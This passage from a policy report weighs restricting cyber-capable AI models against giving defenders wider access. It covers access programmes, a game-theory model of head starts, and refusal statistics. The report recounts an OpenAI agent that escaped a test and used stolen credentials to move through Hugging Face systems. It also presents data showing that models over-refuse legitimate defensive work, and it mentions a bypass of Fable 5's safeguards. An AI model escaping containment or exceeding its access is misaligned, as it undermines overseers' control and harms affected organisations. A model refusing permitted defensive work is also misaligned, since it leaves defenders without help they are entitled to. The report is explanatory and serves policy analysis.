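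Carnegie's reviewers doubted that generative AI would transform disinformation, because repetition and group loyalty often matter more than how realistic a message looks. The 2026 campaigns mostly fit that view. AI seems to have made the work cheaper and the English better. This could still do harm by increasing the number of attempts, but society can absorb many of them. For example, a newspaper can withdraw a planted article and change its rules.

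### The danger of relying on one barrier

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that nonproliferation makes society brittle. If everyone's safety depends on keeping a model away from attackers, one leak or one cheaper training method can expose every hospital and power company at once, and those organisations may have neglected their own defences in the meantime. Hendrycks and colleagues hope better security would prevent leaks, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many organisations already publish their code, data and training methods.

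Restricting who can build models could also leave most software relying on a few of them, so an attacker who found a flaw in one could exploit it in many places. Similarly, worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to another) spread widely in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows.

Society responded to computer worms by strengthening its defences rather than restricting access to computers. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan describe how companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically, and improved browsers, operating systems and patching. Kapoor and Narayanan would take a similar approach to biological attacks, with checks on orders and on access to dangerous materials.

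The history of computer worms is only partly reassuring, because 15-year-olds were able to take down leading shopping sites and search engines before defences caught up, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. Spreading defences out also lets an attacker look for the weakest one. Local defences may fail more often than a single barrier, but each failure usually exposes one place rather than everyone. Such failures are much harder to accept when one could release a contagious virus than when the target is an online shop.

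### The costs to liberty and normal government

Kapoor and Narayanan are also concerned about what a government would have to do to make nonproliferation work. They describe an intervention as "extraordinary" to the extent that it has three features:

- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of harm that someone expects rather than harm that has happened.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool someone else might misuse, and that company's customers.
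- It bypasses normal governance, for example through an emergency declaration instead of a law that elected representatives have debated.

Kapoor and Narayanan do not rule out such interventions, but they want a stronger justification for each feature present. Amodei's proposal to let regulators block risky releases would have the first two features. It would lack the third if a legislature passed it, whereas an emergency order with the same terms would have all three. Kapoor and Narayanan regard American export controls on chips as modest. They worry more about later steps, because a government serious about nonproliferation would also have to restrict open-weight models and access to capable hosted ones, and might eventually limit where researchers can move. They ask supporters to say in advance where they would stop.

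An American law on bomb-making shows how a broad restriction can become narrower. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalized distributing any bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime, so chemistry teachers and curious readers did not bear the burden of stopping bombers.

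Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think predictions of AI catastrophe are such beliefs, since forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Supporters of restriction can reply that for some attacks, proof of the danger will come only with the catastrophe. The principle does not specify how much evidence would justify restriction in those cases.

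Adaptation also burdens people who have done nothing wrong. If social media platforms demand proof that each user is human, dissidents may find it harder to stay anonymous. Biologists have to wait while a supplier screens their orders. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that resilience does not impose costs on AI companies, but this means that hospitals, schools and taxpayers may have to pay for protection against tools they did not build. Most of these burdens seem lighter than a ban on publishing a model, though they fall on many more people.

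### Too little time, or no second chance

Toner admits that her strategy could fail. If AI advances very quickly, society may face several new threats at once, along with economic and political upheaval, and she is pessimistic about its chances. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in public use much better at hacking, which could leave almost no buffer for that capability.

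Societies have often been slow to adapt to danger. AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes how seatbelts, speed limits and drink-driving laws helped road deaths begin to fall around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept growing. But cars had been killing people for decades by then. Bernardi and colleagues note that measures against smoking also took decades after its dangers were widely understood. In their account, a society adapts by repeatedly identifying a risk, choosing a response, then carrying it out and checking whether it works. If models improve faster than institutions can complete these steps, each response may arrive too late.

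Rapid progress also makes restriction harder, because when dangerous capabilities quickly become cheap, a permanent ban has to cover more people sooner. Rapid progress therefore strengthens the case for using restrictions to gain a few months, if that is possible, more than the case for a permanent ban.

Another objection is that society cannot absorb some harms. A country can rerun an election that foreign agents corrupted, and Bernardi and colleagues list reruns in several countries, but it cannot bring back the victims of a pandemic. Supporters of resilience would answer that avoidance and defence work before anyone dies, for example by stopping the attacker from buying the materials. But until those checks are in place, Anderljung and Hazell's argument for restricting a catastrophic capability still applies.

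Toner and many supporters of restriction want some of the same things. When she questions people who call for nonproliferation, she finds they often mean delaying open releases by a year or two, protecting leading American models from theft by China and giving defenders a head start. She doesn't object to those measures. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that restricting access might help in the short run and voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing advanced models in stages for the same reason.

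Toner's disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues matters in practice when a delay is about to end and the power companies are still not ready. Hendrycks and colleagues would keep the restriction for as long as the danger lasted. Toner might support a short extension, but she would expect each further extension to require control over more people and to keep out fewer attackers.

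## The case for giving defenders access first

If a power company could use a restricted model to look for flaws in its own systems, it would have a better chance of fixing them before the restriction ended. Differential access applies this idea by shaping who can use an AI capability, and how easily, so that defenders gain more than attackers.

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, develops this idea for cybersecurity. It criticises AI companies for asking how someone could misuse a capability without also asking which defenders could safely use it. If a company withholds a capability from everyone and attackers find a substitute, the attackers have better tools than the defenders.

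### Three levels of access

The IAPS report proposes three approaches, which become stricter as the capability becomes more dangerous.

| Approach | Capabilities it suits | Main drawback | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk ones, especially those that open-weight models already match | Attackers can use them too | Give many security companies early access and financial incentives to build products that protect critical infrastructure |
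| Manage access | Medium-risk ones, and some higher-risk ones | Checking and controlling users is complicated, and fewer defenders adopt the tool | Let vetted independent researchers write working attacks to test open-source software, while the developer monitors them |
| Deny by default | The highest-risk ones, such as those that would give an attacker the abilities of a hostile state | Most defenders get little benefit | Let a government run the model itself and stage realistic attacks on other organisations to test their defences |

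Even the strictest approach gives some defenders access to the model, or at least its results. In the last example, a bank would learn how a hostile state might break in, but could not use the model on another bank.

The right approach also depends on the defender. *Asymmetry by Design* proposes that developers consider how securely an organisation could use a powerful tool and how much that organisation's safety matters to everyone else. A large security firm may rank high on both. A small water company matters a great deal to its customers but may have nobody who could run the model safely, so it might do better with a finished product from a specialist. For a fairly dangerous model, the paper suggests admitting security firms, software suppliers and operators of critical infrastructure, but not small businesses or the general public.

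### The programmes in operation

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic launched a programme to give defenders access to Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to search their own and open-source code for flaws and to carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks that test a system's defences. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage.

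In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to join Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations where an attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also reportedly received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

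On October 6, Anthropic opened a larger scheme to applicants and began moving Glasswing's members into it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes its three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and writing exploits, which are working attacks on particular flaws. Specialized Access, the tier for Glasswing's members, allows authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and the networks that banks use to pay one another. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each new applicant for that tier.

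In a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 attack tasks, Anthropic's filters blocked all 50 for an ordinary user, 46 for a user with Defense Access and none for a user with Red Team Access, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did with no safeguards. On tasks like these, Anthropic therefore relies on vetting and monitoring, rather than filters, to protect against a dishonest user with Red Team Access.

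OpenAI began piloting a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. By spring it was expanding the scheme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026). In August OpenAI reorganised it into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for general defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced testing. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often its models completed requests for advanced attack techniques. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests for ordinary users and 2% for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available only to Red users, completed 95%.

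OpenAI has since tightened the lower tier for its newest models. By late November, its access rules gave Blue users fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but kept the standard safeguards for them on GPT-6.2 Astra. Only Red members could get fewer refusals from Astra. This fits the IAPS principle that stronger capabilities call for stricter access.

OpenAI also has a partner programme for defenders who would not use such a model themselves. Security companies and consultancies, including CrowdStrike, Cisco and Accenture, use the models when working for their customers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that the partner keeps control of the model, so the customer gets help finding and fixing flaws but no direct access.

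Google launched its Fairwind Program on September 2. It combines Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a model for security work, with CodeMender, a system that finds flaws, then writes and checks repairs. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Flynn (2026) describes early access as a way for defenders to strengthen their systems before attackers can exploit the new capabilities.

| | Anthropic: Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI: Daybreak, formerly Trusted Access for Cyber | Google: Fairwind |
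|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Individuals for the lowest tier, organisations for all three | Individuals for Blue, organisations for Blue and Red | Governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms |
| Verification | Photo ID or business registration; higher tiers also require staff background checks and evidence of security work | Identity check for individuals; for organisations, an outside firm's business check and then OpenAI's own review | No details in the launch announcement |
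| Permitted use | Security work on the member's own systems; work for clients needs separate approval | Work on systems that the member owns or has permission to test; no resale of access | Finding and fixing flaws; only members' security staff may have access |
| Monitoring | Anthropic keeps records of use to look for misuse, with some exemptions | OpenAI monitors use and limits it to approved accounts and projects | No details in the launch announcement, beyond required protections such as multi-factor login |
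| State in late 2026 | Open to applications; Glasswing members are moving to the strictest tier | Open to applications; GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval even within Red | More than 650 partners at launch, with plans to add more |

Glasswing has produced the most public results. Anthropic counted at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, examined 300 published flaws credited to Anthropic or Glasswing and found that attackers had exploited only two, according to The Hacker News. That is encouraging, but some of the other flaws may never have been useful to an attacker, so the low number does not measure how many attacks the programme prevented.

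Outsiders also have trouble checking Anthropic's figures. After a progress report in the spring, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that the company had not released the details behind the figures. He also pointed out that almost none of the flaws had a patch yet.

### How much a head start is worth

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to estimate the value of a defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders have a model before its wider release. In its game, an AI company first decides when a defender and an attacker will each get its new model. The two then race over the same software flaws for 48 weeks, each taking one action per week.

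The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then install the patch gradually over nine weeks, a figure based on the average time software companies take to fix known flaws. The attacker only needs to find the flaw and write an exploit. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also compare it with the old software to see what changed, and build an exploit from that. A finished exploit can do damage every week, but the damage shrinks as more users install the patch.

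Each attempt at finding a flaw, writing or testing a patch, or building an exploit has some chance of success, and a better AI model increases that chance. With Mythos Preview, for example, an attacker has a 31% chance each week of finding a given flaw, and after that a 26% chance each week of turning it into an exploit. The average time for both steps is 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about seven weeks. The table uses the paper's estimates to make the same calculation for three release decisions. It leaves out the time spent installing patches and the fact that attackers could build exploits from them.

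| Who gets Mythos Preview | Average time until the attacker has an exploit | Average time until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Neither, so both use the older Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Only the defender | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

On average, the defender finishes before the attacker only when it has the better model. If both sides have Mythos Preview, both work faster, but the attacker benefits more. If neither side has it, the attacker is slower but still ahead of the defender.

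The full game gives a similar result. When both sides moved from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, and the defender's welfare barely changed, from −13.79 to −13.22. (Welfare falls by 1 for each week in which an attacker exploits a completely unpatched flaw, and by a small amount for each action the defender takes.) Faster patching helped the defender, but attackers also had their exploits ready sooner, and users installed patches no faster. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had only Opus 4.6, attack frequency fell to 0.26 and welfare improved to −9.47.

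A longer window protects the defender for longer, but the company loses money or other benefits while it holds the model back. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on that loss, so they tried a range of values and chose 0.05 per week for their main example. With that value, the best window for the Mythos release was 24 weeks (168 days) in a game with two flaws and 12 weeks in a game with one. The 24-week window improved the defender's welfare by 3.48 compared with immediate public release, and the company lost 1.2. A larger weekly loss would shorten the window, so the game is much stronger evidence for giving defenders a head start than for making it 168 days.

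The chances of success are also estimates. They came from a panel of five simulated experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, all played by the language model GPT-5.1. The panel based its estimates on the models' scores on security tests. Landolt and colleagues varied the estimates to reflect the panel's disagreements, and a head start remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of the trials for each new model. But this check would not reveal an error shared by all five simulated experts, and they may well share some, since they are the same model.

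The game also covers at most three flaws and a single defender. A real maintainer may receive hundreds of reports at once, and some users will install a patch in a day while others never do. The attacker in the game ignores the cost of attacking, which exaggerates the harm, but the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which makes defence too easy.

The most important assumption is that the attacker stays one generation behind until the early-access window closes, however long the company makes it. If a rival released an equally capable model in week eight, a planned 24-week lead would last only eight weeks. The company would then have little reason to keep withholding its own model.

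The real programmes could do better than the game in one respect. In the game, everyone gets the full model when the defenders' window ends. Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the public in June with filters meant to block security work that could also help attackers, and kept the less restricted versions for approved defenders. Defenders can keep an advantage after the public release as long as the filters work.

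### Telling defenders from attackers

Defenders and intruders often make the same requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives this as the reason for checking users as well as requests. Checking the user gives the company information that the request does not contain.

But a passport doesn't show what someone intends to do. It may be useful mainly as a deterrent, because a verified user who attacks someone is easier to trace. Someone using a stolen account isn't deterred in this way, which is why in September OpenAI began requiring individual Daybreak users to log in with a physical security key.

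For Red Team Access, Anthropic also wants evidence of past security work, such as a professional accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. A small testing firm without these can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers and can show a recent report or client reference. This route excludes an honest firm that opened last month. The checks also take time. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, but high demand has slowed its decisions.

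Mistakes can lock out people who have already been approved. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a user describes losing Daybreak Blue after more than a month because of a technical fault. Support staff told the user to apply again, but the new check failed, and staff then said they could not restore the earlier approval. One complaint does not show how common this is, but a defender who loses access during an attack may not have time to appeal.

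### Leaks from the people who have access

Members of these programmes use the models through the companies' services and do not receive the weights, so a careless member cannot leak the model itself. However, a dishonest employee or an intruder could still use a member's account. Specialized Access allows up to 25 users per organisation, so if 200 organisations filled every place, 5,000 people would have access to the version with the fewest safeguards.

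Monitoring can catch some misuse, but it conflicts with confidentiality. A bank may not want an AI company to store a list of the bank's unpatched flaws. Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep their data, but it exempts some organisations and plans to let others store the data in cloud systems they control. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, customers who want no data stored generally need to go through a separate safety process before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

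Details of the flaws that members find can leak too. Glasswing's original agreements included confidentiality terms, which Anthropic says the partners requested. Anthropic relaxed those terms in May so that members could warn other companies, governments and the public, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. Sharing is necessary when the flaw is in someone else's software, but each additional person who knows about an unpatched flaw could reveal it.

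Another way to reduce leaks is to give people the results of a model's work without letting them give it instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner that uses Mythos 5 to look for flaws in a customer's code and suggest patches. The customer cannot ask Mythos 5 to write an exploit. This lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because a description of a flaw is useful to an attacker. The scanner is meant for code the customer owns, so Anthropic still has to stop people from submitting someone else's code.

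### Who chooses the defenders

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how access to the best models has begun to give security companies a competitive advantage. A firm that gets a model early can find flaws that its competitors miss, and customers may switch to it for that reason alone. This gives AI companies power over businesses that may be their customers or competitors. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* warns that a closed programme makes the defensive benefit depend on "a vendor's private allocation decisions", and favours verified access for a wider group.

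When only a few defenders can be given access, it is reasonable to choose them by how many people an attack could affect, as Anthropic did in June. This favours large organisations, but repairing a flaw in widely used software also protects many people who were not given access. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox, for example, helped anyone who installed the update.

Other criteria are political. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might use the tools for attacks. Both concerns are understandable, but a hospital cannot change its country's laws, and its patients need protection as much as patients elsewhere.

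Governments can also overrule the company's choice. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both models for every customer (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The company understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, but it considered the evidence minor and objected to the lack of a transparent legal process. A foreign power company that had planned its repairs around Mythos 5 would have lost access on the evening of June 12 without warning, although the model was available again by August.

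Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually run large security projects of this kind. Such a body could publish its criteria and hear appeals, which would address some complaints about favouritism. It would still have to decide how many applicants to admit. In June, when Glasswing had about 200 current and invited members, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. A programme of that size could not vet every applicant as closely as a small one could vet a power grid's testers, and it would be much more likely to admit an attacker.

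## The case for wide access to AI tools

Supporters of wide access would let anyone use capable AI for security work, without first proving they deserve it, and would concentrate on catching the people who abuse it. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) gives several reasons to expect defenders to benefit more than attackers. Defenders greatly outnumber attackers and have far more computing power. They also control the software that attackers want to break into, so a company can search a new product for flaws before it goes on sale.

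Saxe also thinks defenders have a stronger motive than attackers to adopt AI quickly. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation with older methods, as companies learn when they hire penetration testers. These attackers therefore need better models less than the defenders who keep losing to them.

Jaya Baloo, head of security at the company Aisle, argues that access rules hurt defenders more than they hinder attackers. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, she describes security teams as always short of time, people and tools, while attackers rarely worry about budgets or purchasing rules. Restrictions may also widen the gap between large companies, which can make up for a missing tool by hiring more staff, and small firms or public agencies, which often can't.

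Baloo would ask whether a tool helps defence more than it helps attackers overall, rather than whether it could help an attacker at all, since almost any security tool could. That test works for deciding whether to ban a tool completely, but a precise filter can be worthwhile even for a tool that passes it.

Wide access has also created work for some defenders. Baloo says AI-written reports of flaws have overwhelmed the volunteers who maintain open-source software. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, announced a month's break from reviewing such reports.

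### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face, the company that hosts many of the world's open-weight models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of its machines. Over a weekend, the agent collected passwords and other credentials and moved into several internal systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agent was one of its own AI systems, which had escaped from a test. The case is therefore better evidence of how safeguards affect defenders than of what criminals can do.

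Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. The responders then had to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the material to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they were full of real attack commands and exploit code.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. They used it to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The work took hours instead of the usual days. Because they ran the model themselves, they also did not have to send any of those credentials to another company.

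*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, concluded that defenders need open models because they can use them "without asking anyone's permission". His business depends on such models. In its disclosure, the company drew a narrower lesson, advising defenders to choose and test, before an attack, a model that they can run themselves. It also said the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

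Few organisations could have changed models in the middle of an attack, as Hugging Face did. David Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, points out that hosting open-weight models is the company's business, and that most security teams don't have the skills to make such a change. A hosted model that works the first time would be more useful to them. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme within days of the disclosure, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, but by then the team had already analysed the log.

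### How often models refuse defensive work

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured refusals using 2,390 legitimate requests from an American competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall, but the rate varied greatly with the task.

| Defensive task | Requests refused |
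|---|---|
| Hardening a system, such as by closing off weak settings | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an intrusion | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

The wording of requests also affected how often the models refused them. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the others. They refused students who explained that they were authorised defenders more often than those who didn't (21.8% against 11.6%). When the researchers removed the explanation from the first group's requests, the rate fell to 13.7%.

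One possible reason is that attackers often claim to be authorised, so the models may have learned to treat the claim as a sign of misuse. A model that receives only text cannot check the claim. A student who is refused can rephrase the request, but an automated defence system may leave the job undone.

These figures probably overstate outright refusals, because Campbell and colleagues also counted vague answers and advice to consult a professional. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, while the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused only 6.6%. The averages also don't predict what will happen in a particular case. None of the students' log-reading requests failed, but the hosted models rejected Hugging Face's log because it contained too much attack code.

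Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that average includes people who never ask about security. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, complained that Fable refused even to read a blog post loosely related to security.

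Anthropic has since made the filters more precise. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September version lets ordinary users look for software flaws, and users of its coding tool can expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards. Requests to write exploits or carry out penetration tests still go to a less capable model. This suggests that companies can ease some of the burden on defenders without lifting every restriction. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, also favours removing the safeguards most likely to obstruct defenders and keeping others.

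A high refusal rate is also a poor sign of safety. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same protein-design tasks, changing only the target, for example from an ordinary human protein to a bacterial toxin. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 was the best at refusing the riskier requests while answering the harmless ones, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse than earlier versions at telling the two apart, and refused no more of the riskier requests. Some of the riskier requests may have been legitimate, since a protein that binds to a toxin might be part of an antidote.

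*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes basing refusals on how much an answer would contribute to an attack and how much it would help defenders, instead of on alarming words or the user's stated purpose. Companies would also need to measure the results. Cory Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, suggests reporting how often models refuse approved defensive work and how long an authorised defender waits for access. Ondrejka's company sells AI software to the military and would benefit from easier access, but both sides of the argument could use those numbers.

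### How much risk a release adds

Wide access is harder to assess for open-weight models, because nobody can monitor or withdraw them after release. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging them by their marginal risk, meaning how much they add to the harm that people can already do with a search engine, ordinary software or a closed model. Withholding an open model does not prevent harm if it would give an attacker only what Wikipedia already offers.

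Their test has six steps. The table shows how they applied it in 2024 to two kinds of misuse, with very different results.

| Step | Finding software flaws to attack | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, automate the search | Individuals and online groups target public figures or people they know |
| Assess the existing risk | Attackers already use automated tools | People have long used Photoshop; one bot had made more than 100,000 images |
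| Assess existing defences | Layered security and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software is already widespread |
| Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Open models make it easy for non-experts, and there are real victims |
| Consider new defences | AI can help find flaws and detect attacks | Few work, since the models can run on a phone |
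| State the assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools and invest in them | Models already released will remain usable |
| Result | Low added risk | Considerable added risk |

The result for software flaws is now out of date. No successful attacks were found with the open models of early 2024, but in 2026 even a reporter with no coding experience could find a real flaw with free AI tools. The test is still useful. Kapoor and colleagues found that six of the seven earlier studies they examined had skipped or only partly completed some of its steps, so people who disagreed about the danger were often answering different questions.

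In June, Anthropic used similar reasoning about Fable 5, a hosted model, after the US government restricted it. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers could get past the model's safeguards and have it identify software flaws. Anthropic gave the same task to several less capable models, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot, and they found the same flaws. On that evidence, the bypass gave attackers little they did not already have. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it also trained a new filter to block the technique, even though the filter interrupted ordinary coding work more often.

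How much risk an open model adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose developers release ten open models in turn, and each raises a beginner's chance of completing an attack by one percentage point over the last. The tenth model adds only one point compared with the ninth, but ten points compared with a world without any of them. Developers therefore need to consider the whole series as well as the next release.

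Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their test does not weigh the added risk against a model's benefits and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. A developer who finds an added risk, whether small or large, would still have to judge whether the benefits justify it.

### Speeding up protection

Another approach is to influence which technologies arrive first. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. He called this differential technological development. The order can matter even if every technology eventually arrives. A method for making vaccines quickly is much more valuable if it is ready five years before a cheap tool for designing viruses than if it comes five years after.

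Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related idea called d/acc in the 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The name is short for defensive acceleration, though the "d" can also stand for "decentralised" or "differential". Buterin argues that delaying technology usually does great harm, but that AI deserves unusual care. Buterin would put more effort into inventions that make protection easier than attack, such as ways to clean indoor air and make software more secure. These defences should be decentralised, in Buterin's view, because a government or company that controlled one could use it to control everyone else.

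Investors can help speed up such work. An interview with Buterin by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours advertised a programme for people who want to start defensive technology companies. The programme pays their living expenses for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000.

Both ideas leave room for restricting some technologies. Bostrom explicitly wants to slow some down. In 2025, according to a summary by Coinlive, Buterin proposed holding AI's users, deployers and developers responsible for harm, and creating a way to impose a worldwide "soft pause" through controls on industrial hardware.

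The distinction is easiest to apply to specialised tools. A program that finds and repairs flaws helps defenders more than one that turns each new patch into a working attack, so a funder could support the first and not the second. An open-weight model that can do both jobs speeds up both defence and attack. Calling its release "acceleration" does not settle whether releasing it fits d/acc, because that depends on whether defenders or attackers would gain more.

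### Open to everyone, but monitored

The main objection to wide access is that it also helps people who could not carry out an attack by themselves. As Baloo states it, a capable model puts years of expertise within reach of a beginner, so more people can attempt sophisticated attacks. Saxe's point about skilled teams makes the problem look worse, because if experts gain little from a new model, most of the benefit to attackers may go to beginners, whom many organisations could previously ignore without much risk. And if the release turns out to be a mistake, a developer that has published the weights cannot undo it.

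Saxe proposes that companies keep the most capable models hosted but open them to everyone, monitor their use and respond rapidly to abuse. A company could then reverse its decision to open access if attackers gained too much. Monitoring could also catch a customer who asks an innocent-looking question about a flaw and then probes 40 unrelated companies.

Saxe expects attackers to avoid monitored models. Some have used monitored models anyway, including the hackers who attacked financial institutions in Latin America. Kapoor and colleagues doubted that companies could reliably recognise misuse, because searching for flaws is not wrong in itself. Monitoring should work best against a campaign that needs many requests over several days. It offers much less protection when one answer is enough to cause serious harm, or when the attacker finishes before anyone notices.

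In July, Saxe wrote that AI had mostly improved familiar kinds of attack and had not caused a crisis. By November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reported a marked rise in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Some attackers used cheap open models, and others bought illicitly resold access to hosted ones. But the agency said the attacks were faster and cheaper, not new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. This fits Saxe's advice to spend less effort on restriction and more on basic repairs, such as replacing outdated software and requiring a second proof of identity at login.

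Saxe also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models, although monitoring cannot resolve the objection to open weights. Saxe admits that this would help some attackers, but considers it more dangerous for democracies to run their computer systems on models that the Chinese government could influence. Attackers can already download those Chinese models, so an American model of similar ability would add little to what they can do. A much stronger model would give them new capabilities, and Saxe's argument about existing models would not apply to it.

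## Whom a restriction delays, and for how long

Saxe argues that another open-weight model would add little to the danger, but this depends on attackers already having a similar one. When they do, a company can also achieve less by withholding its model. If a state hacking team can switch to a rival's model within weeks and a small hospital cannot, a restriction aimed at the hackers will mostly delay the hospital. Anyone judging a restriction therefore has to estimate the delay separately for skilled attackers, unskilled attackers and defenders.

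Researchers have mostly measured one part of that delay, the open-weight lag. This is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well.

### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates by a research group that combines many tests into one index. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), publish results from their own tests, including AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). *SoK* (2026) reviews what AI models can do in research on software flaws. The table shows these sources' estimates from 2026.

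| Source and month | Ability tested | Open-weight models | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General | The best ones since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
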